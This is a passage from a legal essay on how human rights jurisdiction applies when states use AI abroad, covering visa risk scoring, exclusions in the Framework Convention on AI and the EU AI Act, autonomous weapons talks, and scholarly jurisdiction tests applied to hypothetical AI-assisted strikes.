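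Applicants refused under these rules have almost no way to challenge the decision. The United States interprets the ICCPR as not protecting them. In *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that American courts generally cannot review a consular officer's refusal of a visa. The officer had refused a Salvadoran man he believed belonged to a gang, a suspicion the man's lawyers traced to his tattoos. The man's American wife could not challenge the refusal either, because the Court held that she had no constitutional right to have her husband admitted. The couple would have had no more recourse if software had drawn the same conclusion from a photograph on Instagram.

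### A risk score computed in England

Suppose a nurse in Nairobi applies online for a British visitor visa to attend a conference in Leeds. Software on a server in England compares her form with earlier applications, her travel history and a dataset bought from a company. It gives her a score of 82 out of 100, and anything above 70 counts as high risk. The score is high partly because the program wrongly matched her with a woman of the same name who once overstayed. An official in Sheffield spends three minutes on the file and refuses the visa.

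If the nurse complains about the refusal, *M.N.* and *Al Hashimi* both count against her complaint. Britain has affected her interests but has no control over her, and that is true whether the official or the program made the decision.

She might do better by complaining about what Britain did with her data, which officials and software searched, examined and used in England. If the reasoning in the British interception case *Wieder and Guarnieri* applies, the interference with her privacy falls within Britain's *territorial* jurisdiction, and she does not have to show that anyone controlled her.

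The British government would answer that the nurse supplied the data herself, whereas the two researchers in the interception case had not chosen to send anything to GCHQ. It would also cite *M.N.*, under which people cannot bring themselves within a state's jurisdiction by applying for something. These arguments are fair for the form, but much less convincing for the purchased dataset and the other woman's record, neither of which the nurse submitted.

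The government could also rely on Lady Justice Andrews's reasoning, since the nurse's private life is in Kenya. But the researchers' private lives were in Florida and Berlin. One way to reconcile the cases is that Ms Al Hashimi wanted a legal status and did not object to how the Home Office had handled information about her.

A more serious difficulty is that judges may treat the data complaint as really a complaint about the visa decision. In *M.N.*, the family also invoked the right to a fair trial, because Belgium had ignored a court order to issue the visas. The European Court of Human Rights held that the proceedings to enforce the order had the same nature as the visa procedure, to which the right to a fair trial does not apply. That ruling concerned a different article, but a court could likewise treat a risk score as one step in an immigration decision.

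The outcome would then depend largely on what the nurse asked for. A demand for the visa would probably fail. A demand that the Home Office separate the two women's records, delete the bought data or explain the score is harder to dismiss as an attempt to enter the country, and would be worth making even if she never applied again. If a court accepted jurisdiction over the processing, she could also use Article 14 to challenge the scoring, though not the refusal, as discrimination against Kenyans.

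No court appears to have settled whether the reasoning about interception applies to visa data. The nurse's argument seems stronger the more her score rests on material officials gathered on their own, as American officials do when they read applicants' social media posts. It is weakest where a program only sorts the answers she typed into the form.

### Why EU law gives a different answer

If the nurse's conference were in Ghent, she could largely avoid this dispute. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds member states when they implement EU law, wherever the person concerned is, and EU law governs short-stay visas through the Visa Code. In *El Hassani* (2017), a Polish consul in Morocco had refused a visa to a Moroccan whose wife and child were Polish. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not ask whether he was under Polish control before holding that the Charter entitled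 him to have a court examine the refusal.

The Charter binds member states only when they apply EU law, and this limit decided *X and X v. Belgium* (2017). Another Syrian family, a couple with three children, had also applied in Beirut for short-stay humanitarian visas and said they would claim asylum. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Mengozzi, thought that the Charter applied and that Belgium should issue the visas. The judges disagreed, reasoning that people who mean to claim asylum want to stay for more than 90 days, which the Visa Code does not cover. Belgium was therefore applying only its own law, and the Charter did not bind it.

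The distinction is a defensible reading of the Visa Code, but its result is unattractive. A tourist refused a visa by a consulate has Charter rights, while a family fleeing bombs loses them if it admits that it plans to seek asylum. Belgium's highest administrative court relied on the ruling in 2018 when it dismissed the appeals of the family in *M.N.*, and the European Court of Human Rights cited it two years later. Neither European court protected such families. The Court of Justice placed them outside EU law, and the Court of Human Rights placed them outside Belgian jurisdiction.

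Where the Charter applies, it limits the software itself. *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) concerned an EU directive under which airlines send passengers' booking data to national police units, which check the data against databases and against criteria meant to identify terrorists and serious criminals. Airlines first send the data for flights into the EU one or two days before departure, when many passengers are still abroad. The Court of Justice upheld the directive but read it narrowly, and its reasoning did not rely on where the passengers were.

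The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The Court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review. It also objected that such systems can be opaque, because a passenger cannot effectively challenge a result if nobody can tell why the program flagged them. Officials must individually check every match before acting on it. This check matters because at least five out of six people whom the automated comparison flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out, on review, to be false matches.

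The ruling's implications are less clear for a model that engineers train on past cases and then freeze. Such a model does not change its own criteria after deployment, so the objection to self-learning may not apply. But if its engineers cannot explain why it scored one applicant at 82 and another at 40, the Court's objection to opacity applies just as strongly. The judgment also interprets a directive about airline passengers, so extending it to ETIAS or to visas requires further argument, though not much, because ETIAS will also check people against indicators set in advance.

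The Court of Justice said that authorities need not reveal the criteria while they are still handling a person's case. If the person goes to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them. The person must also be able to examine them, unless state security is at risk. A traveller refused an ETIAS travel authorisation will have a right to appeal in the country that refused her, and could ask a judge there for the same information.

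## AI laws that leave out military and security use

In 2024 European institutions adopted two sets of rules specifically for AI, an international treaty and an EU regulation. Neither uses the jurisdiction test of the human rights treaties, so that test doesn't exclude people whom a state affects from a distance. But both leave out military use and allow governments to leave out most of what their intelligence agencies do. For people abroad, the rules therefore mainly cover border control and visas, and the EU has postponed its main rules on those until at least December 2027.

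### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Non-European states, including the United States, Israel and Japan, helped negotiate it. Under Article 3(1), each party must apply the Convention to AI activities of its public authorities, and of companies acting for them, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The article does not require the people affected to be in that party's territory, so on its face it would cover a European ministry that uses AI to score visa applicants in Kenya.

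Article 32 lets parties specify the territory to which the Convention applies. The EU has named the territories where its treaties apply, and Ukraine has excluded the areas that Russia occupies. The EU's declaration probably would not exclude the Kenyan applicants if officials ran the software in Europe, because the activity would take place on EU territory. The declaration could be more of an obstacle if officials ran the software at an embassy or on a ship.

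Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the Convention without any conditions. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters took this phrase from the organisation's Statute, and international law still covers military AI. The Statute can hardly have required the exclusion, though, because it has not stopped the European Court of Human Rights from ruling on the bombardment of Ukrainian cities.

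Under Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a party "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. The exemption rests on the "understanding" that these activities are consistent with applicable international law, including human rights obligations, and respect democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) overlooks this condition when it calls the exemption a blanket one. It also misquotes the article as covering "national interests", a much wider category. But governments may well treat the exemption as automatic. The European Commission (2025) already describes national security activities simply as "excluded".

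The condition protects people abroad less than it first appears to, because it refers only to *applicable* law. The explanatory report says that nothing in the Framework Convention is meant to create new human rights obligations. Suppose an American agency uses AI to search the emails of a man in Nairobi. On its usual reading of the ICCPR, the United States could say that it owes him nothing and that the search is therefore consistent with applicable law. A lawyer who thought the ICCPR did protect him would disagree, but this would again be a dispute about jurisdiction, which the Framework Convention would not resolve.

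According to the explanatory report, the Convention covers a system with both security and ordinary uses insofar as its intended use is unrelated to national security. It also covers ordinary police work, unless national security is at stake. So a face recognition program would be covered when police used it to find a burglar, but a government could exempt its use against a suspected spy. The government would normally be the first to decide whether a use concerns national security.

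The Convention is not yet binding on anyone. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Israel and Ukraine, but only the EU had ratified it. The EU did so on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so it does not count towards the three. If the other four ratifications all arrived in December 2026, the Convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

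Even then, victims could not bring a complaint to an international court under the treaty. Parties must set up independent oversight at home and report regularly to a conference of the parties, and they settle disputes with each other by negotiation or other peaceful means. The reports must describe how a party has applied Article 3(1), so a government that exempts its intelligence agencies would apparently have no duty to report on them.

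### Article 2 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act mostly treats AI systems as products. It bans a few uses and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as testing, documentation and human oversight. Article 2(3), in the July 2026 text set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains three exclusions:

- The Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law or affect member states' powers over national security.
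- It does not apply to systems that someone sells or uses *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes.
- It does not apply to a system outside the EU market whose output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes. An example would be a list of targets that an ally's software produces and a European air force uses.

The exclusions apply whoever carries out the work, so they cover contractors as well as armies. But they apply only to AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same image recognition software to an army and to border guards, the Act covers the border guards' use.

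Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* reproduces the lawmakers' reasons for the AI Act's military exclusion. The lawmakers relied on the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and considered public international law the more appropriate framework for defence. They assumed that other law would cover what the Act left out, but governments dispute that assumption for people abroad.

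The boundary of the national security exclusion is uncertain. A Verfassungsblog post says that national security is hard to separate from public security, and that a future ruling could bring the Act's scope into line with earlier case law. In 2020, for instance, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law applied when Britain required phone companies to pass data to its intelligence agencies, even though the purpose was national security. That reasoning concerned duties placed on companies, so it would be a weaker basis for applying the Act to an agency that built and ran its own software.

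The Act normally applies to users outside the EU if the output of their AI system is used inside it. Without an exception, it would cover an American agency that used AI to match a suspect's photograph and sent the name to the German police. Article 2(4) exempts foreign authorities and international organisations that use AI under agreements or cooperation with the EU or its members on law enforcement and judicial matters, but they must provide adequate safeguards for people's fundamental rights. The provision concerns results that come into Europe and does not protect a person in a third country whom European software has flagged to the local police.

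### Migration systems and the delays

The Act is more useful to people dealing with European borders. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes these systems when public authorities or EU agencies use them:

- polygraphs and similar tools;
- software that assesses the risk posed by someone who intends to enter, or has entered, a member state;
- software that helps officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits;
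- software that detects, recognises or identifies people in border management, except to verify travel documents.

The words "intends to enter" show that the lawmakers had people still abroad in mind. If a Belgian office scored an application from a nurse in Nairobi, the office would have to meet the high-risk requirements because it is in the EU, and nobody would have to show that Belgium controlled her. It is less clear whether she could enforce anything herself. Article 86 gives an "affected person" the right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, but Article 2 lists only affected persons "located in the Union". On a literal reading, she would have no right to an explanation from the Belgian office.

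The last item on the list might also cover aerial surveillance in the Mediterranean. Software that counts the people in a dinghy seems to detect people, but software that marks a bright spot on a radar image as a possible vessel may not. An agency could argue that the list does not cover the second program, even though that program leads aircraft to the people on board.

None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them:

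- New systems on the Annex III list must comply from 2 December 2027.
- Systems already in use by then must comply if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- AI components of the EU's large border and police databases have until 31 December 2030 if they enter service before 2 August 2027.

The lawmakers explained the delay by saying that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. This is a fair reason to give more time to a company that must prove its product meets an unfinished standard. It is less convincing for a border agency, which can start recording how often its software is wrong without a European standard. The delay does not affect the Act's outright bans, most of which have applied since February 2025.

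The third deadline gives the EU a small incentive to start ETIAS, its delayed travel authorisation system, before August 2027. Any AI in the system could then run for more than three years before it has to comply, whereas if ETIAS starts in 2028, its AI must comply from the first day.

Some screening tools may fall outside both the Act and the Convention because they are too simple. Both texts define AI as a system that *infers* how to produce its output, and the explanatory report contrasts this with software that follows rules written solely by people. A simple table of nationalities and risk scores would probably not count as AI, even if it harmed applicants through the same feedback loop that campaigners saw in Britain's streaming tool.

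### Autonomous weapons at the UN

Since the AI Act and the Convention exclude weapons, the main place to negotiate rules on them is the UN. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Since 2017 a group of government experts has discussed such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Under its mandate of November 2023, the group was to produce "elements of an instrument" in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. Agreed elements would not bind anyone unless states turned them into a treaty and ratified it.

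Human rights law has played a small part in these talks. The eleven guiding principles that the states adopted in 2019 mention the UN Charter and international humanitarian law but not human rights law. The UN General Assembly went further in December 2023 by affirming in resolution 78/241 that human rights law also applies to autonomous weapons. Campaigners welcomed this, but the resolution does not specify when a state that uses such a weapon abroad owes human rights duties to the people it hits.

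A new protocol to the 1980 treaty would probably also leave gaps. The treaty applies in armed conflict, so a protocol with the same scope would not cover the boat strikes in the Caribbean if, as UN experts argue, there is no armed conflict there. Rules on autonomous weapons would also not cover most AI-assisted targeting. For example, Maven would not count as an autonomous weapon under such rules, because officers approve the targets it helps to produce.

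The UN's human rights bodies start from the right to life instead of the type of weapon. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked the Human Rights Council to call on states to suspend the development and use of lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on rules. In October 2022, in resolution 51/22, the Council asked its Advisory Committee, a group of 18 experts, to study the human rights implications of new military technology. The Council's resolutions and its advisers' studies do not bind states, so they cannot settle whether the Covenant applies abroad. General Comment 36 is not binding either, but it does propose an answer, the impact test.

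### American policy on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has its own rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing the area, time and kind of target before switching the weapon on, since the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

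The directive requires those who use the weapons to follow the law of war, "applicable treaties", safety rules and the rules of engagement. The word "applicable" causes the same difficulty here as in the Framework Convention. The directive is also an internal order, so the Pentagon can change it without Congress's approval, and a victim's family cannot sue over a breach.

### What is left for people abroad

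The position for a European state that has joined the Framework Convention, once that treaty is in force, would be roughly this:

| Use of AI abroad | Framework Convention | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets for air strikes | Excluded | Excluded |
| Searching foreigners' emails for an intelligence agency | The state may exempt it | Excluded if the purpose is only national security |
| Detecting migrants at sea | Covered, unless the state invokes national security | High-risk if the software detects people |
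| Scoring visa applicants | Covered, unless the state invokes national security | High-risk |

In the first two rows, domestic law may still restrict the state, as the German constitution does. But a government can change most of its domestic laws, and in many countries they give foreigners abroad few rights. Humanitarian law applies to the air strikes if there is an armed conflict. In peacetime, general human rights law is often the only external law that applies, so whether the person has any international protection depends on how the dispute about jurisdiction is resolved.

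Because Britain has left the EU, the AI Act would not normally apply to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, even without the Act's military and security exclusions. Britain could also exempt GCHQ from the Framework Convention. A researcher in Berlin whose emails GCHQ searches with AI therefore depends on the European Convention on Human Rights and the judgment in *Wieder and Guarnieri*. If Britain had won that case, neither AI instrument would have protected the researcher.

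### The case for the exemptions

Governments have a good reason to keep secret what an intelligence agency's software looks for, since its targets could change their behaviour if they knew. But this is an argument for confidential oversight, which Germany already has in its Independent Control Council. The AI Act uses a similar compromise for migration systems, which authorities must register in a non-public section of the EU database.

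While states were still drafting the Framework Convention, ECNL (2023), a European organisation that works on the law affecting civil society, argued that a separate blanket exemption for national security was unjustified. Its reason was that human rights treaties already let states restrict rights for national security if the restriction has a clear basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. This argument seems right for surveillance but works less well for air strikes, because states cannot weigh the right to life against security in the same way as they weigh privacy.

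Humanitarian law already covers military AI in part. It imposes a duty to take precautions, and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons. However, each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and the United States has not joined the protocol. It is also debatable whether software that only recommends targets counts as a weapon that needs a review. Humanitarian law also provides no court where the families of the dead can bring claims.

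Military need is the strongest argument against applying the AI Act to military AI. The Act's procedures suit commercial products but would fit badly with an air defence system that engineers have to update every week during a war. A state may also fear losing to an enemy that ignores the rules. That fear is a serious objection to banning a useful weapon, but a weaker one to keeping logs or checking the age of a target database, because these measures also help an army hit its intended targets.

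The same argument does not explain why the Framework Convention had to exclude defence, because the Convention's duties are so flexible. Article 8, for example, requires only oversight and transparency "tailored to the specific contexts and risks", so states could still keep military secrets. The more likely explanation is that some governments might have refused to sign a treaty that covered their armed forces. The United States, Britain and Israel signed the Convention with defence excluded, but none of them had ratified it by October 2026.

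## Which definition of jurisdiction fits remote and automated power

The new AI laws leave out targeting and most intelligence work, so a family's human rights claim over a relative killed in an AI-assisted strike abroad still depends on what "jurisdiction" means in the older treaties. Legal scholars have proposed definitions to replace the courts' shifting tests. They disagree mainly about whether the power to harm someone is enough to create human rights duties towards that person.

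### No threshold for the duty to respect

Marko Milanovic thinks the test of authority and control over a person has no principled limit. Like Leggatt in the Iraq cases, he thinks that killing someone exercises control over them as much as arresting them does. Leggatt limited the test to physical force against a person, but Milanovic sees no good reason to exclude destroying the person's property or reading their emails.

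Milanovic argues that a state can owe a prisoner human rights duties without having a jailer's general control over him. In his example, state X holds a prisoner and lets state Y's agents torture him. Y's agents may do only what X permits, so they lack that general control, but Y surely still has a duty not to torture him. The example answers the possible objection that custody is special because a jailer can violate almost any of a prisoner's rights, while a missile crew can only kill.

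He therefore separates the duty to protect from the duty to respect. A state would owe people abroad the duty to protect only where it effectively controls the area, because it usually cannot restrain other people without such control. The duty to respect would apply everywhere, because a state always controls its own agents and can order them to stop. Harold Koh, the State Department lawyer, drew a similar line in 2010 but still required some authority or control for the duty to respect.

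Like Koh, Milanovic can rely on the ICCPR's separate verbs, "respect" and "ensure". The European Convention is harder to read this way because it says only that states shall "secure" rights. If "secure" does not include respecting rights, it is unclear which clause does.

Under Milanovic's proposal, the words "within their jurisdiction" would still limit the duty to protect, which is usually the more burdensome one. They would therefore not become superfluous, which was the European Court's fear in *Banković*. A state would have to justify shooting someone in a foreign city, but it would not have to police the city or run its courts.

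He concedes that the drafters of both treaties would probably have said the treaties did not cover spying abroad. But he thinks that guessing at the drafters' expectations in this way would also make the Covenant strictly territorial. It would then not have covered Auschwitz, which was in occupied Poland, and people writing in response to the Holocaust cannot have wanted that. This is a good argument against a strictly territorial treaty, but it does not show that the duty to respect has no threshold, since the area test would cover Auschwitz too.

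The line between the two duties may also be hard to draw. In Opinio Juris' *A Response to Milanovic* (2011), the legal scholar Kal Raustiala called the distinction reasonable and workable but expected trouble with the details. For example, it seems better to treat checking the age of a target database as part of the duty to respect, because an army that skips the check may kill people arbitrarily. But the check is also a positive step, so it might look like part of the duty to protect.

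### Power to affect someone's rights

Yuval Shany, who helped to draft General Comment 36, takes a "functional" approach that requires states to protect human rights when they are able to. This duty applies only if the state either has enough power over a person to affect his rights directly, significantly and foreseeably, or is in a special legal position to help. A consulate that alone can renew a stranded woman's passport might be in such a position.

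Shany (2017), in *Cyberspace*, explains that the Human Rights Committee bases jurisdiction on "power" over a person as well as on effective control. In 2014 the Committee applied this standard to American drone attacks and to American surveillance of foreigners' phones abroad. The theory was that surveillance puts people's ability to enjoy privacy within the power of the state conducting it. So although the impact test in General Comment 36 covers only the right to life, the Committee's wider approach can also cover privacy.

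Corsi (2017) goes further in *Drone Deaths Violate Human Rights*, where she argues that a state has jurisdiction over anyone it can target lethally. One of her examples is Monima Bibi, a 67-year-old Pakistani midwife whom a drone strike killed while she was picking okra with her grandchildren. Taken literally, Corsi's test would give a state with long-range missiles jurisdiction over most of the world before it fired any. Such broad jurisdiction is more reasonable if the only resulting duty is not to kill people arbitrarily.

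In *Extraterritorial State Obligations Beyond the Concept of Jurisdiction*, Kanalan argues for dropping the jurisdiction requirement altogether, even for the duty to protect. He points out that freedom of association appears both in the ICCPR, which has a jurisdiction clause, and in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which does not. It would be odd for the same right to have a different reach in each treaty, but that does not show whether the limit should be removed from the ICCPR or added to the other covenant.

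The main objection to all capacity tests is that duties would depend on wealth and technology. A country with satellites and drones would owe more to more people than its poorer neighbour, and could shed duties by selling its drones. For the duty to respect, this does not seem unfair, since a state with more ways to kill people abroad has more occasions to restrain itself. The objection, which Besson sums up as "can does not imply ought", is more serious for the duty to protect. If a drone operator sees a robbery in a foreign street, it would be strange if his state owed the victim help just because it had an armed drone overhead.

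Shany seems to accept part of this objection, since in the Committee's case on the 2013 shipwreck he joined a dissent that required actual and not just potential control.

### Authority or political power

Besson argues that a state has human rights duties towards a person only if its control over them is effective, regular (or at least potentially regular) and "normative", meaning that the state acts as an authority. An army that imposes a curfew acts as an authority because it expects people to obey, whereas a crew that fires a missile without warning gives its victim no instruction to follow. Besson gives a single military strike as an example of one-off control, although she notes that the *Carter* judgment on the London poisoning has loosened the requirement of regularity.

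Her reason is that human rights express people's equal standing under a political authority. A state must treat the people it governs as equals, but it does not govern everyone it can hurt. The legal scholar Lea Raible takes a related view in *Human Rights Unbound* (2020). She defines jurisdiction as political power over individuals and grounds it in the values of integrity and equality. Legal title to territory rests on a different value, stability, so a state can owe human rights duties in places it has no right to hold. In the book's conclusion, she considers why a narrow view of human rights might be the best way to advance claims of global justice. It is unclear how her test applies to a drone strike. An armed drone gives a state power over the person below it, but that power may not be political.

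Under this kind of test, human rights treaties might not bar a state from using an air strike to kill someone whom it could not mistreat in custody. Ryngaert (2012), in *LJIL Symposium*, an online debate about Besson's work, thought a targeted killing would presumably count as "raw power" and so fall outside her definition, which would leave the victims without accountability. He also doubted that the line between raw power and jurisdiction was stable, because a state that kills suspected terrorists announces its reasons and tells others to obey its rules. Milanovic (2012), also in *LJIL Symposium*, complained that Besson had not applied her test to any concrete case, such as a drone strike, a civilian killed by a patrol or the Litvinenko poisoning.

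Besson (2012), in *LJIL Symposium*, accepted that her view leaves a gap in protection, which she called frustrating but inevitable. She criticized Ryngaert's alternative, under which judges would decide case by case whether a person had a "strong nexus" with the state. She argued that if nobody can define the connection in advance, the state cannot have had a duty before it acted.

This is a good reply to Ryngaert, but it does not refute Milanovic's proposal, under which every state knows beforehand that it must not kill anyone arbitrarily. Besson can still argue that other law, such as humanitarian law, forbids many of these killings. But that law provides no court where the victim's family can bring a claim, and her test gives a state a reason to kill a suspect it could capture.

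Ryngaert also worried that rich states might use human rights law to impose their own standards on other countries, such as a poor country that may have chosen looser labour rules to attract investment. He saw no such danger in protecting foreigners from killing and torture, which hardly restricts anyone's democratic choices. That is a reason to give the duty to respect life a wider reach than other duties.

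### Judges and battlefield decisions

Governments also resist a wide test because they do not want judges to review decisions made in combat. The European Court cited practical difficulties with such review in its 2021 ruling on the war in Georgia. In addition, the best evidence may come from secret sources, and a choice that was reasonable under fire may look careless in a courtroom. *The 2021 ECtHR Decision in Georgia v Russia (II)* argues that the Court's ruling seems to rest on considerations outside the law rather than on a sound interpretation of jurisdiction.

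Milanovic takes the worry seriously but would deal with it later in the case. In *Reply to Raustiala, McGuinness, Parrish and Cleveland* (Opinio Juris, 2011), he wrote that he could accept a "very deferential and cursory review" of an Afghan civilian's death in active combat. He objected to judges pretending that the definition of jurisdiction kept the case out of court. He also admitted that a very broad rule might drive states out of human rights treaties, though he did not think this certain.

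Weak review may disappoint a family almost as much as no review, and judges who get used to deferring to the army abroad may start doing so at home. But even cursory review forces a government to give some account of the attack. The case for deference depends on the kind of decision. A soldier at a checkpoint may have two seconds to decide and leave no record. If software ranked a target three days before the strike, officers had time to check it, and logs may show whether they did. Judges would still have reason to protect intelligence sources, but less reason to excuse officers who didn't check the target.

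For now, the European Court is unlikely to adopt such a broad rule. In July 2025, the Grand Chamber ruled on a complaint by the South African runner Caster Semenya, who had challenged athletics rules in the Swiss courts. The Court held that Switzerland had jurisdiction over her right to a fair hearing but not over her substantive rights, such as private life, a distinction that Strasbourg Observers (2025) criticised.

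### One strike, three states

Suppose an officer in state A approves a missile strike on a man in state C. Software running on servers in state B has ranked the man second on a list of suspected fighters, using phone data that A intercepted on its own territory. The missile kills him and a fruit seller standing nearby. Much of the data came from calls made by the man's sister, who lives in another town in C and is unhurt. A has no troops in C, and B's government knows what A uses the servers for.

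If all the tests applied to A, it would owe the three people roughly the following:

| Test | The man | The fruit seller | The sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective control over an area | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Control over a person before the use of force (English Court of Appeal) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Force as control over a person (Leggatt) | Respect for life | Respect for life | Nothing |
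| Proximate targeting (*Carter*) | Perhaps respect for life | Doubtful, as nobody targeted him | Nothing |
| Planned attacks (Ukraine judgment) | Respect for life, but only within a wider campaign | The same | Nothing |
| Impact test | Respect for life | Respect for life, if A could foresee bystanders | Nothing, unless the Committee follows its 2014 approach to surveillance |
| Place of the interference (*Wieder and Guarnieri*) | Respect for privacy, if A used his data | Nothing | Respect for privacy |
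| Milanovic | Respect for life and privacy | Respect for life | Respect for privacy |
| Functional approach | Respect for life, probably also privacy | Respect for life | Respect for privacy, if the effect is significant |
| Besson | Probably nothing for a single strike | Nothing | Perhaps respect for privacy |

Where A has a duty to respect life, it must also investigate the deaths. It might have to investigate even when the killings fall outside its jurisdiction, if the case has special features like those in *Hanan*.

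Some of these results are hard to defend. Under *Carter*, A might owe a duty to the man it meant to kill but none to the fruit seller it killed by accident. Under *Wieder and Guarnieri*, the sister, whom the missile did not hit, has a stronger claim than the fruit seller.

Besson's view could have a similar effect. She accepts that regular surveillance can amount to control over a person abroad, so A might owe the sister some human rights duties after listening to her calls for months. If A had also listened to the man for months, it might have owed him duties under the right to life, because Besson thinks jurisdiction brings in all human rights in principle. But she also thinks the specific duties depend on the kind of control, so a court could limit A's duties to how it handled his data.

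Milanovic's definition fits state A best, because what A owes each person depends on what A did to that person. It is less helpful for state B. Knowingly providing the servers might breach B's own duty to respect life, or it might only be a failure to protect people from A. In the second case B would owe them nothing, since it does not control any part of C. Under the impact test, B could answer that its contribution was not direct, because A's officer made the final decision. If B were Germany, the two-part test from the Ramstein case would apply, and the outcome would probably depend on whether A's strikes systematically broke the rules that protect life. Besson would say B has no control over anyone in C.

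The servers complicate the sister's claim, since A could argue that it searched her data in B. B could answer that A carried out the search. If the European Court followed its reasoning about where an interference takes place, B might have to protect her privacy from A, although she has never been to B.

State C owes duties to all three because they are on its territory. Corsi argues that states must prevent and investigate deaths from foreign drone strikes on their territory. If C agreed to the strike, it may have breached its own duties, but its consent does not cancel A's duties. C's consent may even strengthen the case against A, because under *Al-Skeini* a state can have jurisdiction when it exercises public powers with the local government's consent, for example if C has let A take over part of its policing.

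### Without an officer, or with a contractor

Suppose instead that no officer approves the strike, and the system attacks anyone whose score exceeds a limit that A's forces have set. Most tests give the same result as before, because they concern A's relationship with the victims, not who within A made the decision. Attribution hardly changes either, because A's forces switched the system on and software is not a separate legal person that could be held responsible instead.

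The lack of approval matters more for whether the killing was lawful and how anyone could prove it. With no approving officer to question, investigators would have to find out who chose the limit, how the engineers tested the system and what errors they knew about. Milanovic's argument that the duty to respect is unlimited because states control their own agents also needs adjusting. State A may be unable to control every choice the system makes, but it can decide not to switch the system on.

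Two tests might give a different answer about jurisdiction. *Carter* concerned agents who targeted a particular victim, but here perhaps nobody in A knew the man existed. A court could reasonably reply that whoever set the limit targeted everyone above it.

Automation could also make it easier to establish jurisdiction on Besson's test. Suppose A announces that it will shoot anyone who enters a strip of C's land after dark, and armed drones enforce the rule by themselves for a year. That control is regular, and A is telling people what to do, so it looks more like government than a single strike does. But A could weaken the case for jurisdiction by never announcing the rule. The test therefore seems badly suited to such weapons, because a state could gain a legal advantage by killing without warning.

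In the second variation, an officer again approves the strike, but a private company runs the software for A. This does not affect jurisdiction over the two deaths, because A's officer still gave the order and A's forces still fired. Besson separates two kinds of control that people often confuse: control over the company, which helps to decide whether the company's acts count as A's own, and control over the victim, which decides whether A owed him any duty. Even if the company's mistakes are not attributable to A, A must answer for relying on the company's list without checking it.

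The company's involvement matters more to the sister's claim. If it collected her phone data on its own initiative and sold A only a list of names, A may never have held her data. Her complaint about the collection would then depend on whether A had directed or controlled the company.

The company's home state may have a duty to regulate it. Shany reports that in 2017 the Human Rights Committee told Italy to make sure its technology companies respected human rights abroad, after Italian firms sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. But he would not hold a state responsible for every foreseeable misuse of a useful product, since criminals also use cars, cameras and banks. That limit seems right for a general-purpose language model, but not for software that a company builds to choose people for attack. On Milanovic's model, the home state would have no duty to regulate the company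 for the sake of people in C, because that would be a duty to protect.

Attribution matters most if both changes happen together. Suppose the company also owns the drones, and its system selects and kills the man with no human approval. If A neither directed nor controlled the operation, the killing may not be attributable to any state. His family then could not rely on a duty to respect life, even one that applied everywhere, and would have to show that some state had failed to protect him. C had a duty to protect him but may have had no means of stopping the drones.
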